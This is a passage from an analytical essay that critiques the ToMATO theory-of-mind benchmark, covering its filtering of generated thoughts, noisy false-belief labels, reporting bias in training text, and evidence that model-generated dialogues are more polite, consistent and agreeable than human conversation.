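GPT-4o mini still got more than a quarter of the remaining questions wrong, so the filter didn't simply keep the ones the model could answer. Approving an answer was apparently easier for the model than choosing one. But the filter weakens the argument about timing. Llama's thoughts were valuable because they didn't depend on what readers inferred, and the finished test contains only those that a panel of readers and a language model both accepted.

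*Reading Between the Minds*, a study of how accurately people infer one another's thoughts, found that accuracy varied more between thoughts than between the people guessing or the people whose thoughts they guessed. A test-maker who chooses which thoughts to keep therefore has considerable influence over the scores. The choice could also distort comparisons between personalities. If introverts' thoughts show less in their speech, the filter probably removed more of their thoughts, making the introverts in the test unusually easy to read.

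### Misreadings with nothing hidden

The labels on the false-belief questions also depend on someone's judgement of whether B's guess matches A's thought. To test whether hiding information causes misreadings, Shinoda and colleagues generated new conversations in which each character could see some or all of what is normally private. The table shows how often the judges decided that B had misread A. The 95% intervals are calculated from the number of cases using Wilson's method.

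| Hidden from the other character | Human majority, 200 cases | 95% interval | GPT-4o mini, about 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, personality and thoughts | 51.0% | 44–58% | 46.6% |
| Thoughts only | 32.0% | 26–39% | 40.4% |
| Goal and personality only | 32.0% | 26–39% | 46.0% |
| Nothing | 30.5% | 25–37% | 39.0% |

The human judges found many more misreadings when everything was hidden than when nothing was, a difference too large to be due to chance. This supports Shinoda and colleagues' claim that information asymmetry produces false beliefs.

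The last row is harder to explain. When nothing was hidden, B's model had A's thought in its context, so if A had just written "I feel frustrated", B only had to write "I think that he feels frustrated". The human judges still found a misreading in three cases out of ten.

Some of these may be errors by the judges. If A is both frustrated and worried, and A's thought mentions one while B's guess mentions the other, a judge may count the guess as partly wrong. Llama may also have made real mistakes, by ignoring A's thought or by following its instruction not to reuse a phrase. None of these cases is a false belief caused by missing information, the kind ToMATO was designed to create.

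A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every case in the last row is a judge's error, that judges make such errors equally often when everything is hidden, and that they never miss a real misreading. If $x$ is the true share of misreadings with everything hidden, then

$$x + 0.305\,(1 - x) = 0.51,$$

so $x \approx 0.295$. The judges' other positive verdicts, about 42% of the total, would be false alarms. That is a pessimistic estimate, since Llama probably did misread some thoughts that it could see.

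ToMATO also required GPT-4o mini to find a misreading for each false-belief question, which should remove some false alarms. If the two kinds of judge made errors independently, both would find a misreading in only about 12% of cases with nothing hidden ($0.305 \times 0.39$). But the same difference in wording could easily mislead both. Hiding A's thoughts raised the rate at which GPT-4o mini found misreadings by only 1.4 percentage points when the goal and personality were visible and by 0.6 when they were not, and either difference could be chance. Either seeing A's thoughts hardly helped B guess them, or GPT-4o mini failed to detect the improvement.

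The right answer to these questions is what B wrote about A, whether or not B was correct, so noisy labels don't make the answers wrong. But they make the scores on false beliefs harder to interpret. A guess that doesn't fit A's thought may also fit the conversation poorly, which alone would make it hard for readers to infer. The human majority also found misreadings in 49.8% of the 4,438 second-order questions it judged, but only 30% of the second-order questions in the finished test are labeled as false beliefs. The other 70% may include many guesses that people considered wrong, so comparing the two groups doesn't cleanly separate false beliefs from true ones.

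### How well do people read real thoughts?

Psychologists have used people's own reports as an answer key since the early 1990s, when William Ickes developed a way to measure "empathic accuracy", the ability to infer what another person is thinking and feeling from moment to moment. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers film a person, known as the target, in a conversation or interview.
2. The target watches the recording, pauses it at each point where they remember having a thought or feeling, and completes the sentence "I was thinking/feeling…".
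3. Another person, the perceiver, watches the same recording, which stops at the same points, and writes down what the target was thinking or feeling. The perceiver may be the target's partner in the conversation or somebody who has never met the target.
4. Independent judges rate how closely each guess matches the report.

*Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* used a common scoring system. A guess earned 0 points for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content. The score was the points earned as a percentage of the maximum. The men averaged 20.33% when guessing their partners' thoughts. If someone made ten guesses, a score of 20% could mean that two were essentially right or that four were partly right.

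Ickes said in an interview, Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011), that strangers average about 20% and close friends about 30%, and that married couples do about as well as close friends. He put the baseline at about 5%, which people can reach with a general sense of the conversation and some stereotypes.

ToMATO resembles Ickes's method more than it resembles the Sally-Anne test, since both ask about changing thoughts and use the thinker's own words as the answer key. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) say in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* that the answer more or less has to come from the target, because thoughts and feelings are subjective. ToMATO has the advantage that its recorded thoughts don't depend on memory, but Ickes's method uses thoughts that a person actually had.

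The human score on ToMATO, about 87%, isn't directly comparable to Ickes's 20% to 30%, so it doesn't show that Llama's characters are three or four times easier to read than people. ToMATO's readers choose from four options and would average 25% by guessing, while Ickes's perceivers have to produce the thought themselves. Ickes's judges also give half credit for a similar thought, whereas ToMATO marks each answer right or wrong.

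The thoughts differ as well. Hodges and Kezer (2021), in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, point out that people's minds wander during a conversation, for instance to what they will have for dinner. Perceivers infer a thought more accurately when it is "transparent", meaning that it matches what the target is saying at the time. ToMATO's thoughts should be unusually transparent, because Llama has to base each utterance on the thought before it, no character is told to think about unrelated things, and the filter removed many of the thoughts that were hard to confirm.

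ToMATO's readers do have some disadvantages. Hodges and Kezer describe earlier experiments in which people who read only a transcript were less accurate than people who heard the conversation, though more accurate than people who watched it without the words. Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, report that accuracy also improves as people become more familiar with the person whose thoughts they are inferring. Each ToMATO question comes with only one conversation.

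A fairer comparison would use Ickes's scoring on ToMATO. People and models would read the transcript up to the relevant line and write down what the character was thinking, without seeing options. Judges would then rate each answer from 0 to 2 against the recorded thought. An answer close to the recorded thought would get half credit, so a question with several defensible answers would lower the score less. The comparison would also include the questions that GPT-4o mini rejected, to avoid favouring thoughts that a model can easily confirm.

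## Does using dialogue avoid reporting bias?

Test designers moved from stories to conversations partly to reduce reporting bias, the mismatch between what happens and what gets written down. A story's narrator can give away the answer by explaining what each character knows, but a transcript has no narrator. Shinoda and colleagues adopted this argument from FANToM, an earlier conversation test. The argument is only partly right, because a language model learns to write dialogue from texts that already have the bias.

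### What people leave out

The term "reporting bias" comes from attempts to extract general knowledge from large collections of text. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) challenged a common assumption in that field that the more often people write about something, the more common it is. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" is 15 times as frequent as "was on time". Writers mention people's eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens, though nearly everybody has both.

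The accident figures are especially useful because they include how many accidents really happened. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column isn't literally the number of reports per accident. But motorcycle crashes were over a thousand times as common as plane crashes, and anyone who judged by the text alone would think plane crashes were more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes.

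Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. People tend to say as much as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. They rarely mention that a man has two legs, because the listener will assume it. People also prefer to talk about what interests them or matters to them, so they report how many homes a forest fire destroyed but not how many chipmunks it killed.

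People hardly ever state some of what they know. One of Gordon and Van Durme's examples is that people do and say things for reasons, such as to gain pleasure or avoid suffering. Theory of mind depends on this kind of knowledge. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), written when GPT-3 was a leading model, makes a related argument, drawing on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, to explain why models learn social intelligence inefficiently from text.

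Reporting bias could make misunderstandings more common in written accounts of conversations than in real ones. Suppose one person misreads the other in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and the remaining 900 go smoothly. People later describe 60 of the misunderstandings in writing, because they led to a quarrel or made a good story, but only 18 of the smooth conversations. Misunderstandings then occur in 77% of the conversations they wrote about (60 of 78), but in only 10% of all the conversations.

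More generally, let $p$ be the share of real conversations with a misunderstanding, $r$ the chance that somebody writes about such a conversation, and $s$ the chance that somebody writes about a smooth one. The share of misunderstandings in the written record is

$$q = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,s} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.77.$$

This equals $p$ only if $r = s$, which would require people to find smooth conversations as worth writing about as misunderstandings.

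### Do language models inherit the bias?

Much of the early evidence from language models concerns colour, which is easy to check. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had people rate the usual colours of 521 common objects. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana", presumably because readers already assume bananas are yellow. When the researchers had models such as GPT-2 complete sentences like "Most bananas are…", the models' answers matched the books more closely than they matched people's ratings. For objects with one typical colour, the best model was right 43% of the time, no better than choosing the colour the books mention most often with each object.

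Larger models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave models five worked examples before each question. On objects with one typical colour, the smallest version of GPT-3 scored 20% and the largest scored 82%. Across all objects, the largest version's answers correlated more strongly with people's judgements (0.62) than with the counts from books (0.56). Liu and colleagues concluded that very large models can overcome this type of reporting bias, but cautioned that longer passages may state an object's usual colour even when two-word phrases don't.

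Text also reveals ordinary facts indirectly, which may help large models. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break.

Language models have more trouble with events than with colours. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested whether five models assigned a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. The models chose correctly in 93% to 98% of pairs where one event was impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher. When both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, they chose correctly in only 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation, since impossible events hardly appear in text, but unlikely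 ones appear too often because people find them worth mentioning. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even one with 30 billion parameters didn't match people.

ToMATO's questions resemble the harder kind of pair. Liam could feel determined, annoyed or warm towards Ethan, and the reader has to judge which is most likely at that moment. The generator model makes a similar choice when it produces a character's reaction.

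More recent work suggests that scale helps with some omissions and not others. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle images and text. People who caption photographs seldom say where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, only about 0.1% contain a real spatial description. Across 32 versions of a model that matches images to captions, more data and larger models didn't improve spatial or temporal judgements, and barely improved the handling of negation. Counting improved, but reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

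Some commercial models did very well on parts of the same test. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5% on spatial questions, although no model exceeded 65% on negation. The developers of these commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale or specially collected data explains the high scores. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

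Kamath and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because colour words are common ("black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions) and a colour looks much the same on different objects, such as a shoe and a horse. The word "before" is harder because a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam. Feelings may be more like "before", since people express annoyance with a friend who hides his debts differently from annoyance with a stubborn buyer.

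Training frequencies still affect some recent models even on colour. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) reports experiments in which small Llama and Qwen models put internal representations into words. For Llama 3 8B, a smaller relative of ToMATO's generator, a one-standard-deviation rise in the imbalance between training frequencies multiplied the odds of a colour bias by 6.6. The imbalance alone predicted individual cases only slightly better than chance, so other factors matter too.

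These experiments with colours, events and captions make it unsafe to assume that a large model has corrected for what its training texts leave out. However, none of them tested how a model portrays feelings in a conversation.

### The case for conversation

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of reporting bias to theory-of-mind tests in *FANTOM*. A story condenses a situation, so its narrator has to choose what to include, and those choices can leave clues. Their example is a story that says "Carlos did not see this" and adds that he therefore doesn't know where the apple is. A model can answer a question about Carlos's belief by copying that sentence. A conversation presents the interaction "in raw form", so the reader has to work out who knows what.

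In FANToM's conversations, characters miss information by leaving the room. In one, while Kailey is getting a coffee, Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. One test question is what breed Kailey would think the dog is. The correct option is that she doesn't know, while the wrong option, a golden retriever, has more words in common with the conversation. Other questions require the model to list the characters who know the breed and to answer yes or no for each character.

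When Kim and colleagues required correct answers to a whole set of such questions, people succeeded 87.5% of the time and GPT-4, reasoning step by step, at most 26.6%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result suggests that FANToM blocked some shortcuts. However, the misleading options and repeated questions may have blocked them, rather than the dialogue. To isolate the effect of dialogue, researchers would have to give models the same scenes as both stories and conversations.

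The sentence about Carlos is also an odd example of reporting bias. If Carlos was out of the room, the reader can infer that he doesn't know where the apple is, so a narrator who followed Grice's maxim wouldn't state it. The sentence fits the other cause of the bias better. Countless people didn't see the apple move, and the story mentions Carlos because his ignorance matters to the plot. Either way, the test-maker could delete the sentence and keep the story.

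Dialogue can contain clues of its own. People in a real room would see Kailey leave, but a transcript contains only what is said, so FANToM's characters announce that they are going to get a coffee, and later that they are back. These lines reveal less than the sentence about Carlos, since they don't state what Kailey doesn't know, but they mark exactly the part of the conversation she missed.

ToMATO doesn't need such announcements, because both characters stay for the whole conversation. But its readers don't see the scenario, so they have to learn the situation from what the characters say. Liam tells Ethan that they have "been friends for years", which Ethan already knows. People say such things to press a point, as Liam is doing, so the line isn't unnatural, but it also gives readers background they would otherwise have got from the scenario.

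Shinoda and colleagues take up FANToM's argument that using conversations reduces reporting bias and comes closer to real situations. ToMATO also uses conversations, and adds characters with different personalities. Shinoda and colleagues don't test whether the bias fell. They counted telltale words only in the answer options, and even there FANToM did worse than SocialIQa, which describes its situations in short narratives.

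### A narrator's choices and a generator's habits

The argument for dialogue is that it removes the narrator, who chooses what to mention or omit. But the model that generates the dialogue is also skewed by its training data, which affects what happens in the story. Removing the narrator doesn't reduce this skew.

In the invented example, misunderstandings make up 10% of real conversations and 77% of written ones. If a generator reproduced the written share, its collection of transcripts would contain far too many misunderstandings, even though each transcript would be complete, with no narrator to leave anything out. A real generator wouldn't copy the written share so exactly. Liu and colleagues' results show that large models can depart from the frequencies in text, and the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot changes its output further.

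Text written by language models can also leave out what people leave out. The training data for LLaVA-1.5, an image model, include many descriptions written by GPT-4. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.6% of these data describe a relation in time and only 1.4% contain a real negation. GPT-4 had instructions to include counts and positions, but none to include relations in time or negations.

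FANToM does not fully remove even the narrator's selection of what to include. A single model, a version of InstructGPT, generated the conversations with access to all the information that any character had, and it had to include something for the absent character to miss. The model was therefore much like a narrator who writes only in dialogue.

ToMATO does better here because the model playing Liam can't see Ethan's thoughts or goal, so it can't hint at them for the reader's benefit. This is a good reason to use two separate models rather than one, whether or not the dialogue sounds more natural.

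But people still chose the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues designed the ones used in ToMATO to test how well models pursue private goals, so the characters haggle, persuade and deal with awkward social situations. A conversation in which one person asks when the shop closes and the other says six o'clock would be a poor test of that. The instruction to have a different thought at every turn probably makes the conversations even more eventful. These choices could also have contributed to the high rate of misreadings in ToMATO, but Shinoda and colleagues give no comparable figure for people, so readers can't tell whether the rate is too high.

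The model being tested and the model that wrote the conversations have usually learned from similar texts, so the skew may be hard to notice in the scores. If Llama writes a friend's reaction to match how friends tend to react in novels and online posts, another model that learned the same patterns will easily predict it. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a similar effect when models judge whether one statement follows from another. They tended to be right when the answer agreed with patterns of word frequency, and made more errors when those patterns were weak or misleading. A test made of generated conversations may contain too few cases where the usual pattern is wrong.

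This skew does little harm to the claim that ToMATO's items are sound puzzles, because a question about an unusually quarrelsome conversation is still fair if the text supports the answer. But it is a serious problem for the claim that the dialogues represent human social behaviour, since a transcript can accurately record a scene that seldom happens.

Researchers could check for the skew by running one scenario many times. For example, they could generate 200 conversations in which a man offers to help a friend with his debts, and count how often the helper feels annoyed. They could then ask people who had recently helped a friend with money what they felt at the time. Self-reports have their own errors, but a large difference between the simulated helpers and the real ones would suggest a skew.

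### Do the characters say too much about their feelings?

Grice's maxim is a principle of conversation, so it applies to speakers as well as narrators. People leave out feelings that the listener can see or guess, and they hide others on purpose, so understanding real conversation requires theory of mind. If generated characters name their feelings more often than people do, the test will be easier than real conversation.

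ToMATO's instruction to speak "based on your thought" gives some reason to expect its dialogues to avoid reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions, and found that instructions can greatly change what people mention. With the instructions from a standard captioning project, two captions in 100 mentioned something absent and two described a relation in time. When the instructions asked for such details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking only for counts and positions didn't lead people to mention time.

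The comparison isn't exact, since ToMATO prompts the model to think about a feeling, not to mention one. A character who feels hurt could respond by changing the subject. But Llama has to write the feeling out just before the character speaks, which makes it easy to repeat.

More mentions also wouldn't necessarily mean better information. Words for counting appear in 12.4% of LLaVA-1.5's training data and 10.8% of the captions people wrote for the standard project. Yet Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0% of LLaVA's data actually describes how many things are visible, compared with 10.4% of the human captions. They found that many of GPT-4's counts and positions were wrong. A generated character might similarly use many words for feelings without convincingly conveying how somebody feels.

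In the published conversation between Liam and Ethan, nobody states the answer to the question, and Liam never says that he is annoyed. But he says "I can tell when something's bothering you", from which the reader learns that Ethan is troubled and that Liam has noticed. The sentence about Carlos does roughly the same thing in narration.

Shinoda and colleagues' word-overlap baseline gives a rough idea of how much the characters repeat their thoughts aloud, because each question quotes the line that followed the thought.

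| Mental state | Word overlap, first-order questions | Word overlap, second-order questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Intention | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Desire | 32.0% | 37.9% |
| Emotion | 35.6% | 28.5% |
| Knowledge | 42.3% | 40.2% |

Characters seem to repeat what they know more than what they feel. For guesses about the other person's feelings, the score is barely above the 25% expected from random answers, and the difference could be due to chance. This counts against the suspicion that ToMATO's characters constantly announce their emotions.

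It isn't strong evidence, though, because the baseline counts every shared word, including those unrelated to feelings, and misses synonyms. A character who thinks "I feel anxious" and then says "I'm worried" has stated the feeling without repeating the word. The baseline also compares thoughts from different turns, so if a character said he was worried in every line, his words would match all of his worried thoughts about equally well, and the baseline would do no better than guessing.

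A direct count would be more useful, and Shinoda and colleagues don't report one for their characters' speech. ToMATO contains roughly 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of dialogue, easily enough to estimate how often characters use words such as "worried", "want" and "believe". The difficult part is choosing what to compare it with:

- Llama could play the same scenes without writing thoughts first. A lower rate would show that the prompt makes the characters more explicit.
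- People could improvise the same scenes, which would keep the subject matter constant while replacing the model with human speakers.
- Film scripts and recordings of spontaneous talk would help to show whether Llama's characters speak more like people or more like characters invented by writers. These would need matching by topic, since friends discussing debts will mention worry more than friends discussing football.

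Human raters would have to separate real references to a mental state from stock phrases, because an automatic word count would include both. For example, when Ethan says "you know how it is", he is not making a claim about what Liam knows.

The raters could also mark whether a character states the answer to each question, hints at it, or leaves the reader to infer it. Researchers could then score models separately on each group. If a model did well only when a character had stated the answer, it would be relying on the same kind of clue that Kim and colleagues wanted to remove from stories.

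## Do generated conversations resemble human ones?

Shinoda and colleagues argue that conversations between two models are closer to real ones than earlier test material, but they didn't compare ToMATO's dialogues with human ones. Other researchers have compared generated and human dialogues, using different models and scenes. Their results suggest which features of ToMATO's dialogues are likely to be unrealistic, though only a study of those dialogues could confirm this.

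### One writer or two?

An early comparison tested whether it matters how many models write a conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, ran SOTOPIA's scenes in three ways with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B:

- One model, knowing both characters' goals and secrets, wrote the whole conversation as a script.
- Two models each played one character, without access to the other's goal or secrets.
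- Two models each played one character and could read the other's goal and secrets.

In ToMATO, each of two models has information hidden from the other. Zhou and colleagues ran 450 conversations for each model and arrangement and had GPT-4 score, from 0 to 10, how well the characters achieved their goals.

| Model | One model writes a script | Two models, private information | Two models, shared information |
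|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.44 | 6.95 | 7.45 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8.40 | 7.49 | 8.30 |

The scripts scored higher partly because the characters acted on knowledge they shouldn't have had. In one type of scene, two strangers at a party try to find a friend they have in common. A model that has both lists of friends can make a character ask about the right person almost immediately. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts, compared with 39% of the way through conversations where two models kept their lists private. In bargaining scenes, 94% of scripts ended in a deal, but only 30% of the conversations with private information did.

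These results support ToMATO's use of two models. They don't show that a 30% deal rate is realistic, because Zhou and colleagues give no rate for people bargaining over the same goods, who might well reach a deal more often.

Nine graduate students read pairs of conversations and chose the one that sounded more like what two people would say in that situation. They clearly preferred scripts to conversations between two models with private information, which were wordy and repetitive. In one conversation between two models, a driver who has been at the wheel for five hours asks her friend to take over. The friend thanks her for driving so far and asks what else she can do to make the driver feel less tired. In the script of the same scene, the friend notices the driver yawning.

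The conversations with a more realistic distribution of knowledge had a less realistic style. Private information probably didn't cause this, since Zhou and colleagues noticed much the same style when two models could read each other's goals, though they didn't have raters compare the two settings. Writing one turn at a time is a more likely cause.

They also tried to combine the advantages of both methods by training GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and then having it play the characters separately. Its turns shortened to about 15 words, and raters no longer significantly preferred the scripts. But its characters closed 93% of their deals, because the model had learned the scripts' tendency to reach agreement easily along with their style.

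ToMATO's prompt limits each turn to one or two sentences of speech, which should prevent the worst wordiness. It also has character B write down a guess about A's state of mind before speaking. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that such notes might help models handle private information. Nobody rated ToMATO's conversations against scripts or human talk, so it is unknown whether these measures make the dialogue more natural.

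### Misunderstandings and evasions

Human conversations contain a good deal of confusion. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated ones do too. They took 300 human conversations from debates and from business, academic and government meetings. They gave three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4) 30 turns of each conversation, with a summary of what came earlier, and had each model write the next 30 turns for all the speakers. They compared these with the 30 turns that people had actually spoken, using averages over the whole collection because any one conversation could have continued in many ways.

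The CoCoEval benchmark covers ten kinds of inconsistent or uncooperative behaviour. The language model o4-mini counted them. The table shows the average number of turns with each behaviour in a 30-turn continuation that GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1 trained on human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
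| Getting a fact wrong | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding another speaker | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Giving redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repeating what was said | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Persistently disagreeing | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Interrupting | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Evading a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Leaving one's intention unclear | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

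The plain prompt was an instruction to write human-like conversation in the style of the turns so far. In 9,000 turns, o4-mini found 81 misunderstandings among the people and none among GPT-4.1's speakers. GPT-4.1's speakers also never evaded a question or left their intentions unclear, but they repeated themselves more than the people did.

The generated speakers weren't always more agreeable than people, however. In one set of formal debates, where disagreement is expected, GPT-4.1's speakers disagreed persistently about four times as often as people did (1.40 times per continuation, compared with 0.34).

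Kamoi and colleagues also asked the models for the missing behaviour. The prompt listed the ten kinds and told the models to include them about as often as they had appeared in the conversation so far. The next table shows o4-mini's consistency ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The human conversations averaged 5.2.

| Model | Turns written at a time | Plain prompt | Prompt listing the behaviours |
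|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 30 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 9.8 | 1.5 |

Ratings of how well speakers cooperated followed the same pattern. When a model wrote 30 turns at once, the instruction made little difference. When GPT-4.1 and Claude wrote one turn at a time, as Llama does in ToMATO, they went far past the human level, probably because a model writing one turn can satisfy the instruction by adding a misunderstanding to that turn, and then does the same at the next one.

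GPT-5.1's score of 4.6 is close to the human average, but its conversations were still odd. In one, researchers at a meeting keep misunderstanding their professor on the same technical point, and the professor keeps correcting them. Training GPT-4.1 on human conversations brought its consistency score to 5.3, almost exactly the human level, but it repeated itself about five times as often as people did. In one of its meetings, the speakers just exchange remarks like "That's right" and "Alright". Large errors can therefore cancel out in a single score for realism.

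To check o4-mini's counts, five doctoral students marked the same behaviours in 1,080 turns from 36 conversations, and Kamoi and colleagues calculated how well the counts per conversation correlated.

| Behaviour | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and o4-mini | Turns found by people, on average | Turns found by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting | 0.73 | 0.67 | 33.4 | 12 |
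| Repeating what was said | 0.37 | 0.61 | 18.4 | 23 |
| Evading a question | 0.36 | 0.66 | 16.8 | 38 |
| Leaving one's intention unclear | 0.21 | 0.67 | 9.8 | 42 |
| Misunderstanding another speaker | 0.00 | 0.21 | 4.6 | 6 |

The students agreed well on interruptions but not at all on misunderstandings, the behaviour that matters most for theory of mind. Misunderstandings were rare in this sample, which makes agreement harder to measure, but the result is still a reason for caution about relying on judges to find them. o4-mini also found four times as many unclear intentions as the students did. Because it found hardly any in generated text, most of the excess was probably in the human transcripts, so the first table likely exaggerates the difference in unclear intentions between human and generated conversations. The choice of judge also matters, since the "Instant" version of GPT-5.1 found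 only six unclear intentions and no misunderstandings in the same turns.

The study also makes human speech look tidier than it is. Before the comparison, o4-mini removed fillers, needless repetitions and fragments from two of the six collections of transcripts, and it later found no interruptions in either. The original speech would have differed more from GPT-4.1's.

Meetings and debates are unlike ToMATO's private conversations between two people, but Kamoi and colleagues also ran a small check on two-party conversations. They had GPT-4.1 take over the person's part in 25 long exchanges between a person and a chatbot. The real users misunderstood something 0.48 times per continuation, compared with 0.00 for the simulated users, and disagreed persistently 0.92 times, compared with 0.20.

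ToMATO's human judges decided that B had misread A in about half of all cases, but those misreadings are in B's private thoughts, whereas CoCoEval counts misunderstandings that show in what people say. Ethan can wrongly think that Liam is annoyed and still give a reply that would suit any friend who had offered help. When people misunderstand each other, one often responds to the wrong thing and the other corrects them, which shows a listener what each had thought. If ToMATO's misreadings seldom surface this way, the test has many false beliefs but few exchanges in which people discover them. Counting the visible misunderstandings in the 753 conversations would show whether this is so, provided the judges could agree on what counts as one.

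### Politeness and agreement

Generated conversations also tend to be nicer than human ones. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families hold chatroom conversations, mostly among two to eight characters. They compared these with two large collections of typed chats between pairs of crowdworkers.

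The models' messages were more positive than people's and contained fewer words of disagreement or negation. Each message was also closer in meaning to the one before it, and this similarity tended to grow as a chat went on. Topics from the first few messages kept coming back. In one chat, a character mentions a park at the start, and the characters then discuss picnics and relaxing there without suggesting another place. People used more informal language, more words for emotions and more words about other people.

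The crowdworkers had little reason to quarrel, because their task was to get to know each other or discuss set topics. The models were even more positive. But Bian and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated characters had no conflicting goals either, so the result may not carry over to ToMATO's bargaining scenes. Bian and colleagues also found that a small Llama model's chats became steadily more positive as the group grew beyond five characters, an effect that ToMATO avoids.

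They propose two causes. One is the text that models learn from, and their evidence concerns the jobs that models gave to characters.

| Kind of work | Share of the world's workers | Share of job mentions in Google's digitised books | Share of the roles that models invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6–62.2% |
| Farming, fishing, forestry and elementary work | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7–6.4% |

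This is reporting bias again. GPT-4 wrote ToMATO's characters, so their occupations may be skewed in the same direction. The other proposed cause is training on people's preferences. In two datasets of preferred and rejected responses, of the kind developers use to train chatbots, the preferred responses were more positive and closer in meaning to the prompt.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is only correlational. To test the second, researchers could compare the same model's conversations before and after preference training. Bian and colleagues found that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less consistently positive than the rest, and o3's tone didn't differ significantly from that of one of the human collections. They suggest that reasoning before speaking may weaken the tendency to agree. ToMATO's characters also think before they speak, but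 a sentence beginning "I feel" is much less reasoning than a model like o3 does.

In a more controlled comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 models the same customer roles and had them talk to the same automated customer-service agent about flights and shop orders (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). The people were acting too, so the results can't be explained by people having real problems and models having imagined ones.

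For each measured behaviour, such as a polite phrase or a complaint, the researchers compared the model's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

If people complained in 10% of turns and a model in 5%, the similarity would be 67. The overall index averages such scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model scored 76.0. The gap was wider for communication style, where people scored 87.4 and the best model scored 60.8. Simulated customers supplied all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something else, whereas a person would have objected. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" because the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

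Newer and stronger models didn't reliably do better, except within the GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, worse than most general models. Replacing Llama 3 with a more capable model may therefore not make ToMATO's dialogues more human.

Two other comparisons also found differences between generated and human conversations. *Real or Robotic?* (2024) compared 100,000 real exchanges between people and chatbots with versions in which a model played the person, and found low resemblance in both style and content. The simulations were better when the person wrote like a language model. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) examined 1,270 generated conversations between people of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher. In most models, both speakers strongly adapted their word choice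 to each other, whatever their rank, though the GPT models adapted less.

If ToMATO's characters are similarly accommodating, the test will contain too few of the people who are hardest to read, such as those who take offence but won't admit it. A good score would then show that a model can follow cooperative speakers.

### Generated phone calls

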